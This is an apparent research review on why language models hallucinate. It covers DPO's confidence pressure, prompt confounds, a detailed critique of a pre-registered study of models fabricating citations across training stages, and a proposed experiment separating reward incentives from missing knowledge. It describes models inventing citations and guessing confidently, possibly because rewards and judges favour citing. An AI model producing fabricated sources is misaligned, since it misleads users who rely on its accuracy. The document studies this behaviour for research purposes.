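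Fine-tuning on facts that are new to a model may teach it to guess, as may imitating the confident answers in its fine-tuning examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the effect of new facts by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained them. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what it knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

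*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two mechanisms that earlier studies proposed, neither of which requires a reward. A model may respond to unfamiliar questions the way it learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples, or the names it has just learned may become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Experimenters can reduce these effects by limiting the fine-tuning data to facts the base model already answers correctly. Testing several checkpoints during fine-tuning would help detect them, because they should grow as the model learns the new facts.

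A model might also learn from its own false answers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) followed 1,955 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered falsely during training. The model's scores generally rose after it generated those answers. But for the questions whose false answers appeared latest in training, the score had already risen from 65 to 78 well before those answers appeared, so some of the increase must have had another cause.

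#### The training objective

The formula used in preference training can increase confidence regardless of which answers people prefer. The DPO loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the other answer's, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

which is always negative, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. The pressure weakens as the gap grows (σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 when βΔ is 0 and about 0.05 when it is 3), but it never disappears.

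Huang and colleagues compared standard DPO with a version that puts a ceiling on βΔ. After eight passes through the data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling. Both versions used the same preference data, so a reward for guessing can't explain this difference. After one pass, however, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591. The missing ceiling therefore matters much more in prolonged training, and it probably explains only a small part of the overconfidence in models that had a single pass.

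#### Prompts and answer formats

Post-trained models follow instructions better than base models, which makes it hard to design a fair comparison. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls comparisons on free-response questions difficult for this reason. A base model may continue a list of questions instead of answering, while a post-trained model instructed to reply "with only the entity name" may follow the instruction by giving a low-confidence answer. Including example answers in the prompt helps the base model, as in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, but the post-trained models need the same examples for the comparison to be fair.

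Changing the prompt can have a larger effect than changing the weights. Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models both in their usual chat format and with the question alone.

| Model | Base model, two examples | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question | Share of the increase that remained without the chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
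| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The first three columns of figures count confident errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase, but for Llama and Qwen3 most of it disappeared when the chat format was removed. They also claim to use the same prompt throughout, but the bare question lacks the instruction and two examples given to the base model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so their results couldn't show whether the models were miscalibrated in general or only in conversation. Part of the effect may come from the model's role in the conversation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident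 in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

Answer length can also distort the comparison. A version of Mistral-7B with only supervised fine-tuning looked far more cautious than its base model, with 13 confident errors against 186. But it replied in sentences of about ten tokens, compared with about three for the base model, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average probability. When Huang and colleagues reduced the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

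Experimenters can remove many of these differences by training several copies from one checkpoint. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. Confidence from the copy trained with supervised fine-tuning was most useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early, while confidence from the copy trained with reinforcement learning was most useful for combining finished answers. Because the copies started from the same checkpoint, the training methods caused the difference. To isolate the effect of the reward, experimenters must also use the same training method for every copy, as in the penalty experiments.

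## A worked case: a pre-registered study of fabricated citations

Naboulsi studied whether rewards lead models to invent citations by comparing checkpoints and testing prompts, probes and a simple automated judge. Naboulsi pre-registered the study in May 2026, publishing the hypotheses and analysis rules before asking any model a question. It is one of the few experiments built to separate the incentive explanation from the capability one, so other designers can learn as much from its mistakes as from its results.

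### Questions, models and prompts

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each subject has 100 questions about each of three kinds of work:

- well-known works, such as academic papers with at least 1,000 citations;
- obscure real works, with 2 to 49 citations;
- invented works, for which no correct citation exists.

Naboulsi searched four databases for each invented title and rejected it if a real title was close in wording or meaning. In a trial on 30 pairs of near-duplicates, the test of meaning caught all 30. It also wrongly flagged three of six pairs of related but different papers, but this kind of error only reduces the number of usable questions.

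The main analysis used twelve open checkpoints from the Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B families. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO and a final release. Every checkpoint answered every question once under each of four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers.

- The neutral prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt also asked for at least two academic citations in a standard format.
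- The permission prompt told the model to say so if it wasn't certain that a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.
- The length prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

An answer counted as a fabrication if the model invented at least one of its citations. An answer with no citations counted as honest, whether the model admitted ignorance or ignored the question. This rule has a large effect on the results for base models.

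### Fabrication at each stage of training

The rise in fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7% applies only to obscure works, although the paper's abstract presents it as overall. The table gives the unadjusted rates for all questions and prompts together. Its last column is approximate, calculated by dividing the second column of figures by the first.

| Checkpoint | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabrication | Share of citing answers with a fabrication |
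|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| After DPO | 76.1% | 49.4% | 65% |
| Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| After DPO | 79.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
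| After DPO | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

In two of the three families, answers with citations were about as likely to contain a fabricated one before post-training as after it, so the models fabricated more because they cited more often. In Tülu 3 8B, the share of citing answers with a fabrication rose, but those answers also contained more citations (1.8 on average, up from 1.2), and each extra citation is another chance to include a fake one.

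Naboulsi points out that the base models' low rates partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. The low rates are therefore not a sign of caution. Including example answers in the prompt, as Nakkiran and colleagues did in their experiments, would have made the comparison fairer.

About 60% to 68% of the rise was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any stage that used preferences or rewards. The models may have learned to cite by imitating the fine-tuning examples. A researcher could test this by removing the examples that contain citations and fine-tuning again. DPO added another 12 to 16 percentage points, so preferences may also have contributed. Tülu 3's final stage, RLVR, added almost nothing. We can infer little from this about rewards in general, because the answers RLVR rewarded probably included few citations.

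### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise fastest for obscure works. The test used odds, the chance of a fabrication divided by the chance of none. With each stage of training, the odds for obscure works grew 1.09 times as fast as those for well-known works, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. Because the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

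The registered design had 23 checkpoints and about a 97% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size at the 5% significance level. The initial test used only twelve, which lowered the chance to 73%, or 54% under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Naboulsi noticed the shortfall after seeing the null result and added three checkpoints from the registered list, under a rule that depended on statistical power and not on the estimate. This raised the chance to 83%, or 69% under the strictest correction. With all fifteen checkpoints, the relative growth was 0.93, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.01. Any faster growth for obscure works is therefore likely to be very small, at least in models like these.

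This would count against the incentive explanation only if that explanation made the prediction. Naboulsi argues that a model that fabricates because it can't retrieve a work should behave similarly on obscure and invented works, since it can produce neither. A model that fabricates because it was rewarded for it should behave differently, because an honest answer would differ between the two.

The second half of this argument doesn't work if nobody checks the citations. Suppose a citation earns 1 point if it passes and loses 1 if a rater catches it as a fake, while an answer without a citation earns 0. Let q be the chance that the model's citation is real and c the chance that a rater catches a fake. Citing then earns, on average,

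q + (1 − q)(1 − 2c) = 1 − 2c(1 − q)

The table applies this to three invented values of q.

| | Well-known, q = 0.9 | Obscure, q = 0.2 | Invented, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for citing, no checks (c = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward for citing, 60% of fakes caught (c = 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Fabrication rate if the model always cites | 10% | 80% | 100% |

If raters never check citations, any citation earns the full point, so the reward creates no incentive to treat obscure and invented works differently. Any difference in the fabrication rate would come from the model's knowledge. The incentives would differ only if raters caught some of the fakes, but the study's hypothesis depends on raters seldom checking.

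The capability explanation doesn't require equal rates either. As Fan and colleagues' experiment suggested, a model may know something about an obscure work and recognise an invented title as unfamiliar. Either explanation is therefore consistent with equal or unequal rates, so comparing the rates can't distinguish between the explanations.

The registered test also compared obscure works with well-known ones, although the argument for the design is based on comparing obscure works with invented ones. The published coefficients allow that comparison too. The table shows how fast the odds of fabrication grew per stage, relative to well-known works in the same subject.

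| Subject | Obscure works | Invented works |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Medicine | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Case law | 1.04 | 0.86 |

In academic research, fabrication grew faster on obscure works than on invented ones. The same was true, less clearly, in case law, but in medicine fabrication grew slightly slower on obscure works. Neither explanation predicts this difference between subjects. Naboulsi notes that fabrication on invented works started high and may have had less room to rise, but the study doesn't test this.

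### Asking for citations

The strongest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed. The citation prompt raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in post-trained models, but lowered the average rate from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three original base models. This decrease did not hold for Qwen2.5-72B, a fourth base model added later. The table gives unadjusted rates.

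| Base model | Neutral prompt | Citation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

The three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, but this is not much evidence of honesty. Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen behaved like a post-trained model. Its pretraining text may have contained many requests followed by answers, which would have taught it to comply before any post-training.

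The length prompt tested whether answers contain more fabricated citations just because they are longer. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45% of answers under that prompt and 74% under the citation prompt, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

The number of citations might explain much of it, though. Among answers that cited anything, the average rose from about 1.4 citations under the length prompt to 2.2 under the citation prompt. If each citation independently had a 45% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would have a 45% chance of containing a fake, and an answer with two would have a 70% chance (1 − 0.55²). Fakes probably cluster in the same answers, which would make the effect of the extra citations smaller. But when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained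 models' responses to the citation prompt fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Reporting the share of individual citations that were fake under each prompt would have shown more directly whether each citation was more likely to be fake or the models just cited more.

#### Following instructions

Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following could produce the whole prompt effect. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model that is asked for two citations and knows only one real source must either disobey or invent the second. It may invent the citation because it follows requests in general, even if no rater ever rewarded a fake one.

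The length prompt can't rule this out, because it doesn't ask for anything the model might be unable to supply. A better control would measure how often the model complies when it can do so honestly. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) included a condition like this, in which the prompt listed candidate papers and asked the model to pick five. If a checkpoint rarely picks five real papers from such a list, its failure to cite from memory shows little about honesty. If two checkpoints comply equally well with the list but one invents far more citations without one, a difference in general obedience is less likely to be the cause.

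The wording of the demand also matters. "Give at least two sources" forces a model that can't recall two to either disobey or guess, whereas "give up to two sources, or none if you know of none" is just as explicit but allows an honest answer. When asking for citations from memory, Naser instructed the model to list at least eight papers and cite only those it was confident existed. A model that can recall only five suitable papers can't follow both instructions.

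Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in commercial systems. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and those written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references. But in Naboulsi's pilot on one small commercial model, the length prompt raised fabrication more than the citation prompt did. The commercial models planned for the main study were never run, so it is unclear how far the study's prompt effect extends beyond open models.

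### Permission to be unsure

The paper discusses the permission prompt only briefly, though this prompt bears most directly on whether models can avoid these errors. The table gives unadjusted fabrication rates for base and post-trained models together.

| Kind of work | Neutral prompt | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Invented | 55.0% | 13.9% |

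Adding one sentence to the prompt removed about three quarters of the fabrications on obscure and invented works and less than a third of those on well-known works. The model's weights and available knowledge were the same, so most of the fabrications on obscure and invented works were avoidable.

The prompt also made the models cite less: the share of answers containing a citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. The share with citations but no detected fabrication fell from about 34% to 21%, and the share with a fabrication fell from about 34% to 11%. The models therefore lost roughly 0.6 apparently good cited answers for each answer with a fabrication they avoided, compared with about 1 if they had withheld citations at random. They had some ability to tell which citations to withhold, but it was far from perfect.

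Naboulsi describes the abstention rate as near zero and suggests that small open models may seldom abstain. The difference from these figures may be because an answer can omit a citation without explicitly saying "I don't know". For a study of fabrication, withholding a citation is often the behaviour that matters.

This result fits the incentive explanation's prediction about changing the prompt better than it fits ignorance alone. But it doesn't show where the default behaviour came from, because any model that follows instructions should fabricate more when told to cite and less when told to admit uncertainty. The prompt also includes a preference but no numerical penalty, so the result can't show whether the models would become more cautious as the penalty increases.

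### What the probes detected

Naboulsi also tested whether activations distinguish invented citations from real ones. A probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements distinguished new true statements of that kind from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored only 0.434 on citations. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.40 and 0.63, so 0.434 is no better than chance. Even the best of the 33 layers scored only 0.528. But a probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions.

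The first result is a warning against relying on a general truthfulness probe. The second probe shows that the model did have an internal sign of fabrication, but this probe may have detected something more superficial than whether the work exists.

Naser trained classifiers only on features of the citation text, such as the number of authors and the year, without looking anything up or using activations. A simple linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.726, and a more flexible one reached 0.876. The citations came from other models, and more than half of those labelled hallucinated were probably near matches to real papers, so these scores can't be compared exactly with 0.886. They still show that a text-only baseline is necessary, and Naboulsi's study doesn't include one.

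The study checked whether the probe was merely detecting difficult questions. It measured difficulty by how often the base model produced any citation in four answers, and a probe trained to predict this from the activations scored only 0.522 at identifying fabrications. This is a very weak baseline, because the subject alone scores about 0.61 on the verdicts for all twelve checkpoints. Legal citations were most often real and medical ones least often, so a probe that recognised legal citations would have had an advantage even if it could not detect whether a particular case existed.

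The second probe also read activations from the words of the citation, after the model had written them, so it can't show whether the activations contained a usable warning before the model began the citation. These results come from a compressed copy of Tülu 3 8B because Naboulsi couldn't afford to run the registered 70B model.

### A judge that counts citations

In the last experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless rater would favour the models that fabricate more. He trained a simple judge on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. The judge preferred OLMo 2's final model to its base model in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs of answers. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared, at 51.6%, but this figure is weak evidence because 856 of the 904 pairs were ties.

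The judge therefore mainly rewarded quantity, as Naboulsi concludes. It is less clear whether real raters would do the same. The judge's training set contained equal numbers of base and post-trained answers from Tülu 3, and the paper doesn't mention human preferences as labels. If the judge learned to tell the two groups apart, its preference for post-trained answers came from that training, and its success on OLMo 2 shows only that post-training made both model families cite more.

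Even with a realistic judge, this study could show only that a reward could favour citing, not that a reward used in training actually did. Testing that requires changing the reward during training, which this study doesn't do. *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer. It trained a legal model with a reward that favoured citing, and the number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. A reward for citing can evidently produce more citations, but this count doesn't show how many were false.

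### Reliability of the measurements

It is hard to tell whether an obscure source exists, and the study's labels contain many errors. Naboulsi first looked up each citation in databases, then had a language model with web search check the ones the databases had not confirmed. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, weighted to represent the whole set, this procedure was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for labeling every citation real. It caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it labeled fabricated were fabricated. Naboulsi did the hand-checking alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

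The database step wrongly confirmed more fabricated citations than expected. In a hand-checked sample of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed, 8 were fabricated. The language model then reviewed 6,852 such citations and judged 27% fabricated. This correction increased the difference between the citation and length prompts from 13 to 28 percentage points. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on how the citations are checked.

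The language model's verdicts also shifted during the work. It classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of questions and models hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that the shift differed between stages of training (p = 0.83) and no clear sign that it differed between prompts (p = 0.12). A second review of 500 citations changed about one verdict in six. It also found no detectable difference between prompts, but it could have missed one because it had only about 62 citations per prompt in each of the two periods tested.

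The comparison can be biased even if the language model checking the citations is equally likely to make an error on each one. It can wrongly flag only answers that contain citations, so false alarms affect post-trained models far more than base models, and answers with two citations more than answers with one. False alarms can't account for a rise from 5% to 57%, but they make smaller differences between prompts less certain.

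The scoring could also mislead in two other ways. The language model used as a judge was prompted to assess only whether the source existed, so a real paper unrelated to the claim counted as honest. Post-trained models also sometimes restated the premise of a question about an invented work. If the citation extractor picked up the invented title, the answer may have counted as a fabrication even though the model added no source of its own. This might explain why the length prompt produced more fabrications than the citation prompt on invented works (68% versus 61%).

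The paper is a single-author preprint, so its analysis still needs independent checking. Its unusually full record of changes and mistakes makes checking easier. Most of the problems described here are visible only because Naboulsi published the necessary figures.

### Lessons for the next design

Several parts of the study are worth copying:

- Fix the questions, the outcome measure and the analysis before running any model, and recalculate statistical power if the set of models shrinks.
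- Decide in advance which results would count against the hypothesis. An early draft of one of Naboulsi's rules allowed the hypothesis to survive every possible outcome, and reviewers of the draft caught it.
- Use a bare question as the neutral prompt. Naser's control told models not to cite, so it couldn't show whether they would cite on their own.
- Hand-check citations from the main experiment as well as the pilot. The database step had passed its pilot check, with about 4% disagreement.
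- Have the automated judge review some of the same citations again later, to detect drift.

Other parts need to change:

- Measure what each checkpoint can retrieve when it must answer. The number of times others have cited a paper is a poor substitute, especially across models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.
- Count correct citations, fabricated citations and explicit abstentions separately, and ask for the same number of citations in every condition that requests them.
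- Test compliance with a list of real sources, and give base models example answers.
- Use at least two annotators, record when the judge made each verdict, and keep its model and search tools fixed.
- Compare every probe with a classifier that sees only the citation's text and subject.
- Choose a comparison on which the two explanations disagree. Obscure and invented works don't provide one unless the reward for citing them differs.

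## Combining the interventions in one experiment

A penalty stated in the prompt may not overcome a model's habit of guessing, and retraining may change what the model knows. Using both interventions in one experiment can help compensate for the weakness of each.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, call for part of such an experiment after reviewing 312 papers and reports. One of their five hypotheses is that rewards favour answering. They find that several studies support it, but that experiments on the reward itself are limited. In the test they say is still missing, researchers would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one base checkpoint, keep the data, training budget, optimisation and evaluation the same, and repeat the training with several random seeds. They would then measure hallucinations, useful coverage and unnecessary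 abstentions on the same questions.

That test varies the reward but not what the model knows. The experiment proposed below varies both, and most of its parts come from studies that used them separately.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. It trained copies of Qwen3-14B with four different rewards, using the same questions, question order and number of updates, and repeated each run with three seeds. But all four rewards penalised wrong answers, so the main experiment compares ways of applying a penalty. An appendix compares a penalty with an accuracy-only reward, using three models and two question sets. The copies trained with a penalty did better on a penalised score in all six comparisons, but only one of them scored above 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Much of the improvement may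 therefore have come from answering less.

### Teaching the facts

The experimenter starts by inventing 15,000 people with unique names and randomly chosen attributes. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) did this for 100,000 people. Their birth dates have 67,200 possible values and most other attributes have 100 to 1,000, so a model would rarely guess one correctly. But the city where a person works depends on the employer, so a model could infer it without having been taught it. The main test should therefore leave it out.

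An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training text, as in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Suppose the experimenter writes 100 short articles about each of 12,000 people and picks one fact about each person to test. The experimenter randomly assigns that fact to appear in 0, 5, 20 or all 100 of the person's articles. All 12,000 names are then equally familiar, and only the number of exposures to the tested fact differs. The other 3,000 people never appear in training.

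The articles should word each fact in many ways. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), this variation is crucial for a model to learn the fact instead of memorising a passage. A pilot study would adjust the exposure levels until the model recalled one group of facts almost always, a second group sometimes and a third almost never.

After reading the articles, the model needs brief fine-tuning on unrelated questions to learn the answer format and to abstain some of the time. Too much of this training would spoil the experiment, as it did in Yin's *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026). Yin trained Qwen2.5-14B to reject causal claims that the evidence didn't support. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a copy given only the fine-tuning also reached 100%. That left no room for improvement, so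 Yin couldn't measure the effect of the reward.

### Training the copies

All copies start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They train on the same 5,000 questions, 1,000 from each of the five groups of people, with a prompt that permits abstention but doesn't mention points.

| Training | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | – | – | – |
| Accuracy-only | +1 | 0 | 0 |
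| Three-way, λ = 3 | +1 | −3 | 0 |

The copies trained without a reward show what the extra practice does by itself. They also show whether an accuracy-only reward creates guessing or the penalty suppresses guessing that was already there. Guessing doesn't require a reward. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a classical Chinese model that had only been pretrained. Invented historical events had 2.39 times the perplexity of real ones, which means they were much less predictable to the model. But the model used more words of uncertainty on questions it could answer than on questions it couldn't.

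It is hard to train a model on the same data without teaching it to prefer some kind of answer. Yin tried a placebo that scrambled which answer went with which claim, and the resulting model rejected 91.1% of well-supported claims. Under GRPO, a constant reward has the opposite problem of producing no updates, because no answer scores above the group's average.

A better control is to have the starting checkpoint answer every training question eight times, then fine-tune the no-reward copies on all of those answers, whether correct, wrong or "I don't know". This gives the copies practice without selecting for any outcome. Because they are fine-tuned and the other copies are trained with reinforcement learning, this control can't rule out every side effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison between the two rewards doesn't have this limitation, since both groups are trained the same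 way.

Before interpreting the results, the experimenter should check that the optimiser has passed on the penalty and that the training samples contained some abstentions.

### Testing the copies

The main test uses the 10,000 people who didn't appear in reward training, 2,000 from each group. Each copy answers one question about each person under three prompts:

- a prompt that permits abstention;
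- the same prompt with a stated confidence target of 0.75, which matches a penalty of 3;
- a prompt that requires an answer.

The experiment needs to give every copy of the model the stated target, including copies whose reward never depended on one. When Terven and colleagues raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.03 percentage points in copies rewarded for following it and by 2.23 points in copies whose reward did not depend on it. An experimenter who tested only the first group could have credited the reward with a drop that also occurred without it.

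Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, matters as much as the number of errors. In experiments with search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found that a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led to refusals on 99.9% of questions. Errors on facts the model almost always recalls should be counted separately, because Simhi and colleagues showed that a model can get a question wrong despite knowing the answer.

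The experimenter also fits a probe to the starting checkpoint's pre-answer activations to predict whether the forced answer will be correct. Fitting a new probe to each trained copy shows whether training changed that signal. These probes need the same controls as probes used to compare checkpoints.

Grading should accept every correct way of writing an answer, in both training and testing, because a grader can easily penalize correct answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. They oversampled some kinds of response, so these figures don't estimate the overall error rate.

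### What each explanation predicts

The next table uses invented abstention rates to show the pattern each explanation predicts. The first number in each pair is for withheld facts about people with familiar names, and the second is for facts taught 100 times. Forced-answer accuracy should be near 0% on the withheld facts and near 100% on the taught ones, whatever the reward.

| Reward in training | Target stated in test | Ignorance alone | Poor self-knowledge | Incentive |
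|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20% / 5% | 12% / 12% | 20% / 5% |
| None | Yes | 20% / 5% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 10% |
| Accuracy-only | No | 20% / 5% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 0% |
| Accuracy-only | Yes | 20% / 5% | 10% / 10% | 1–60% / 0–10% |
| Three-way | No | 20% / 5% | 70% / 70% | 85% / 8% |
| Three-way | Yes | 20% / 5% | 75% / 75% | 90% / 8% |

The columns show what the earlier predictions for single tests imply for each combination of reward and prompt. The incentive explanation predicts only loosely how copies rewarded only for accuracy will behave when the prompt states a target, because a strong habit of guessing may override the prompt.

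The other groups make the test harder to pass by accident. A copy trained with a penalty of 3 should decline questions it gets right in fewer than 75% of forced attempts and answer the rest. The people who never appeared in training are there to detect a model that decides whether to answer from the name alone.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance alone explains the errors | Three-way copies give far fewer wrong answers on withheld facts than accuracy-only copies, at the same forced-answer accuracy |
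| The starting model can't tell what it knows | A probe on the starting checkpoint separates taught from withheld facts, and the three-way copies decline mainly the withheld ones |
| The model guesses because of the incentive | Accuracy-only and three-way copies guess equally often on withheld facts, although the optimiser passed its checks and the probe found a usable signal |
| The accuracy-only reward created the guessing | Accuracy-only copies guess no more often than no-reward copies |

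If the probe fails on the starting checkpoint but succeeds after training with a penalty, poor self-knowledge was a cause and the reward helped correct it. A probe that works on the starting checkpoint is weaker evidence when the three-way copies abstain indiscriminately, because the model may be unable to use what the probe detects.

The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference must be to count as an effect. Yu and colleagues, who study whether an intervention can improve reasoning while reducing factual reliability, require the whole confidence region to lie beyond margins fixed before the evaluation. None of the 58 sources they checked met that standard. Their result doesn't concern the effect of rewards on guessing, but a similar rule here could require wrong answers on withheld facts to fall by more than 5 percentage points while forced-answer accuracy changes by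 less than 5. A result that doesn't meet this rule would leave the question open, because a noisy experiment can miss a real effect.

### Why the causes add up to more than 100%

Even a clear result would not divide the errors neatly between incentives and missing knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 600, although it can recognise that it can't answer 450 of them. Suppose also that a penalty makes it abstain on all 450, while it still answers every question it knows.

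| Change to the model | Wrong answers left | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | – |
| Add a penalty | 150 | 75% |
| Teach all the missing facts | 0 | 100% |
| Give it perfect self-knowledge, without a penalty | 600 | 0% |
| Give it perfect self-knowledge and a penalty | 0 | 100% |

The penalty removes 75% of the errors and teaching removes 100%. These add up to 175% because 450 errors required both a missing fact and a reward for guessing. Either intervention alone prevents those errors, so they count towards both percentages.

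Improving a model's self-knowledge removes no errors under an accuracy-only reward, because a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention. With a penalty for wrong answers, the same improvement removes the last 150 errors. Testing self-knowledge only under the accuracy-only reward could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that poor self-knowledge doesn't matter.

The order of the changes also affects how many errors each one removes. If the penalty comes first, it removes 450 errors and teaching removes the remaining 150. If teaching comes first, it removes all 600 and the penalty removes none. Averaging the two orders attributes 225 errors to the incentive and 375 to missing knowledge, or 37.5% and 62.5%. These shares add up to 100% only because of the averaging rule, and no change to the model in this example removes exactly 225 errors.

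An estimate of how much hallucination is due to incentives therefore needs a stated intervention and a stated starting point. For example, training a particular checkpoint with a penalty of 3 instead of 0 might remove 450 of its 600 errors on a given set of questions. The estimate should also include the number of correct answers lost, which is zero in this example but rarely zero in practice.

The choice of baseline also matters in the results of Wei and colleagues. Llama made 68% fewer errors after training with a penalty than after accuracy-only training, and 61% fewer than before either kind of training. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of changing the reward.

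Experimenters also choose the size of each intervention. In the example, teaching the model a random half of the missing facts would remove 50% of the errors, and a small penalty might remove fewer than 75%. Comparing these percentages therefore doesn't show which cause is more important.

### How many questions and training runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models that answer the same questions:

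n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness in each model's answers to a single question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers sampled per question.

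With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each σ², detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,400 questions with one answer each, or about 450 with ten answers each. The formula assumes independent questions, which is a reason to ask only one about each person. Miller found that when questions are related, the true standard error can be three times the usual estimate.

These numbers apply to two particular trained copies and don't show whether another training run would give the same result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually report.

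In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning with small computing budgets, Verma (2026) estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per kind of training if the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points. A 3-point difference takes 44 runs, and a 2-point difference takes about 99.

Both sources of noise can go into one calculation. With m runs per kind of training, a standard deviation s between runs and K answers per question, the standard error of the difference is approximately

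√[2s²/m + (ω² + 2σ²/(K·m))/n]

The smallest difference the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times this value. The table uses Miller's illustrative values, ten answers per question and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs.

| Runs per kind of training | Detectable difference, 500 questions | Detectable difference, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2 points | 11.6 points |
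| 10 | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 6.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 40 | 5.2 points | 3.8 points |

A reasonable plan is therefore 20 runs for each kind of training, or 60 runs altogether, with 2,000 questions per group. With only three runs, asking more questions would barely help. Terven and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether making the reward depend on the stated threshold improved the score. The differences for their three seeds were +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019, and the confidence interval included zero.

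The 20 runs shouldn't all use the same invented people. In experiments with agents that click on a screen, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found that the choice of training data and unexplained variation between runs mattered much more than the seed. The experimenter could create four sets of people and, for each kind of training, train five copies on each set. All three kinds would share the same sets, so an unusually easy set would not favour any one of them.

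Many fewer runs would be enough to detect a very large effect. Three would easily detect the 43-point drop in Llama's error rate that Wei and colleagues' penalty produced relative to accuracy-only training. More runs are needed to check that forced-answer accuracy stayed about the same, and to find out whether an accuracy-only reward increases guessing compared with no reward. They would also matter for larger models if the penalty reduced their errors by less.

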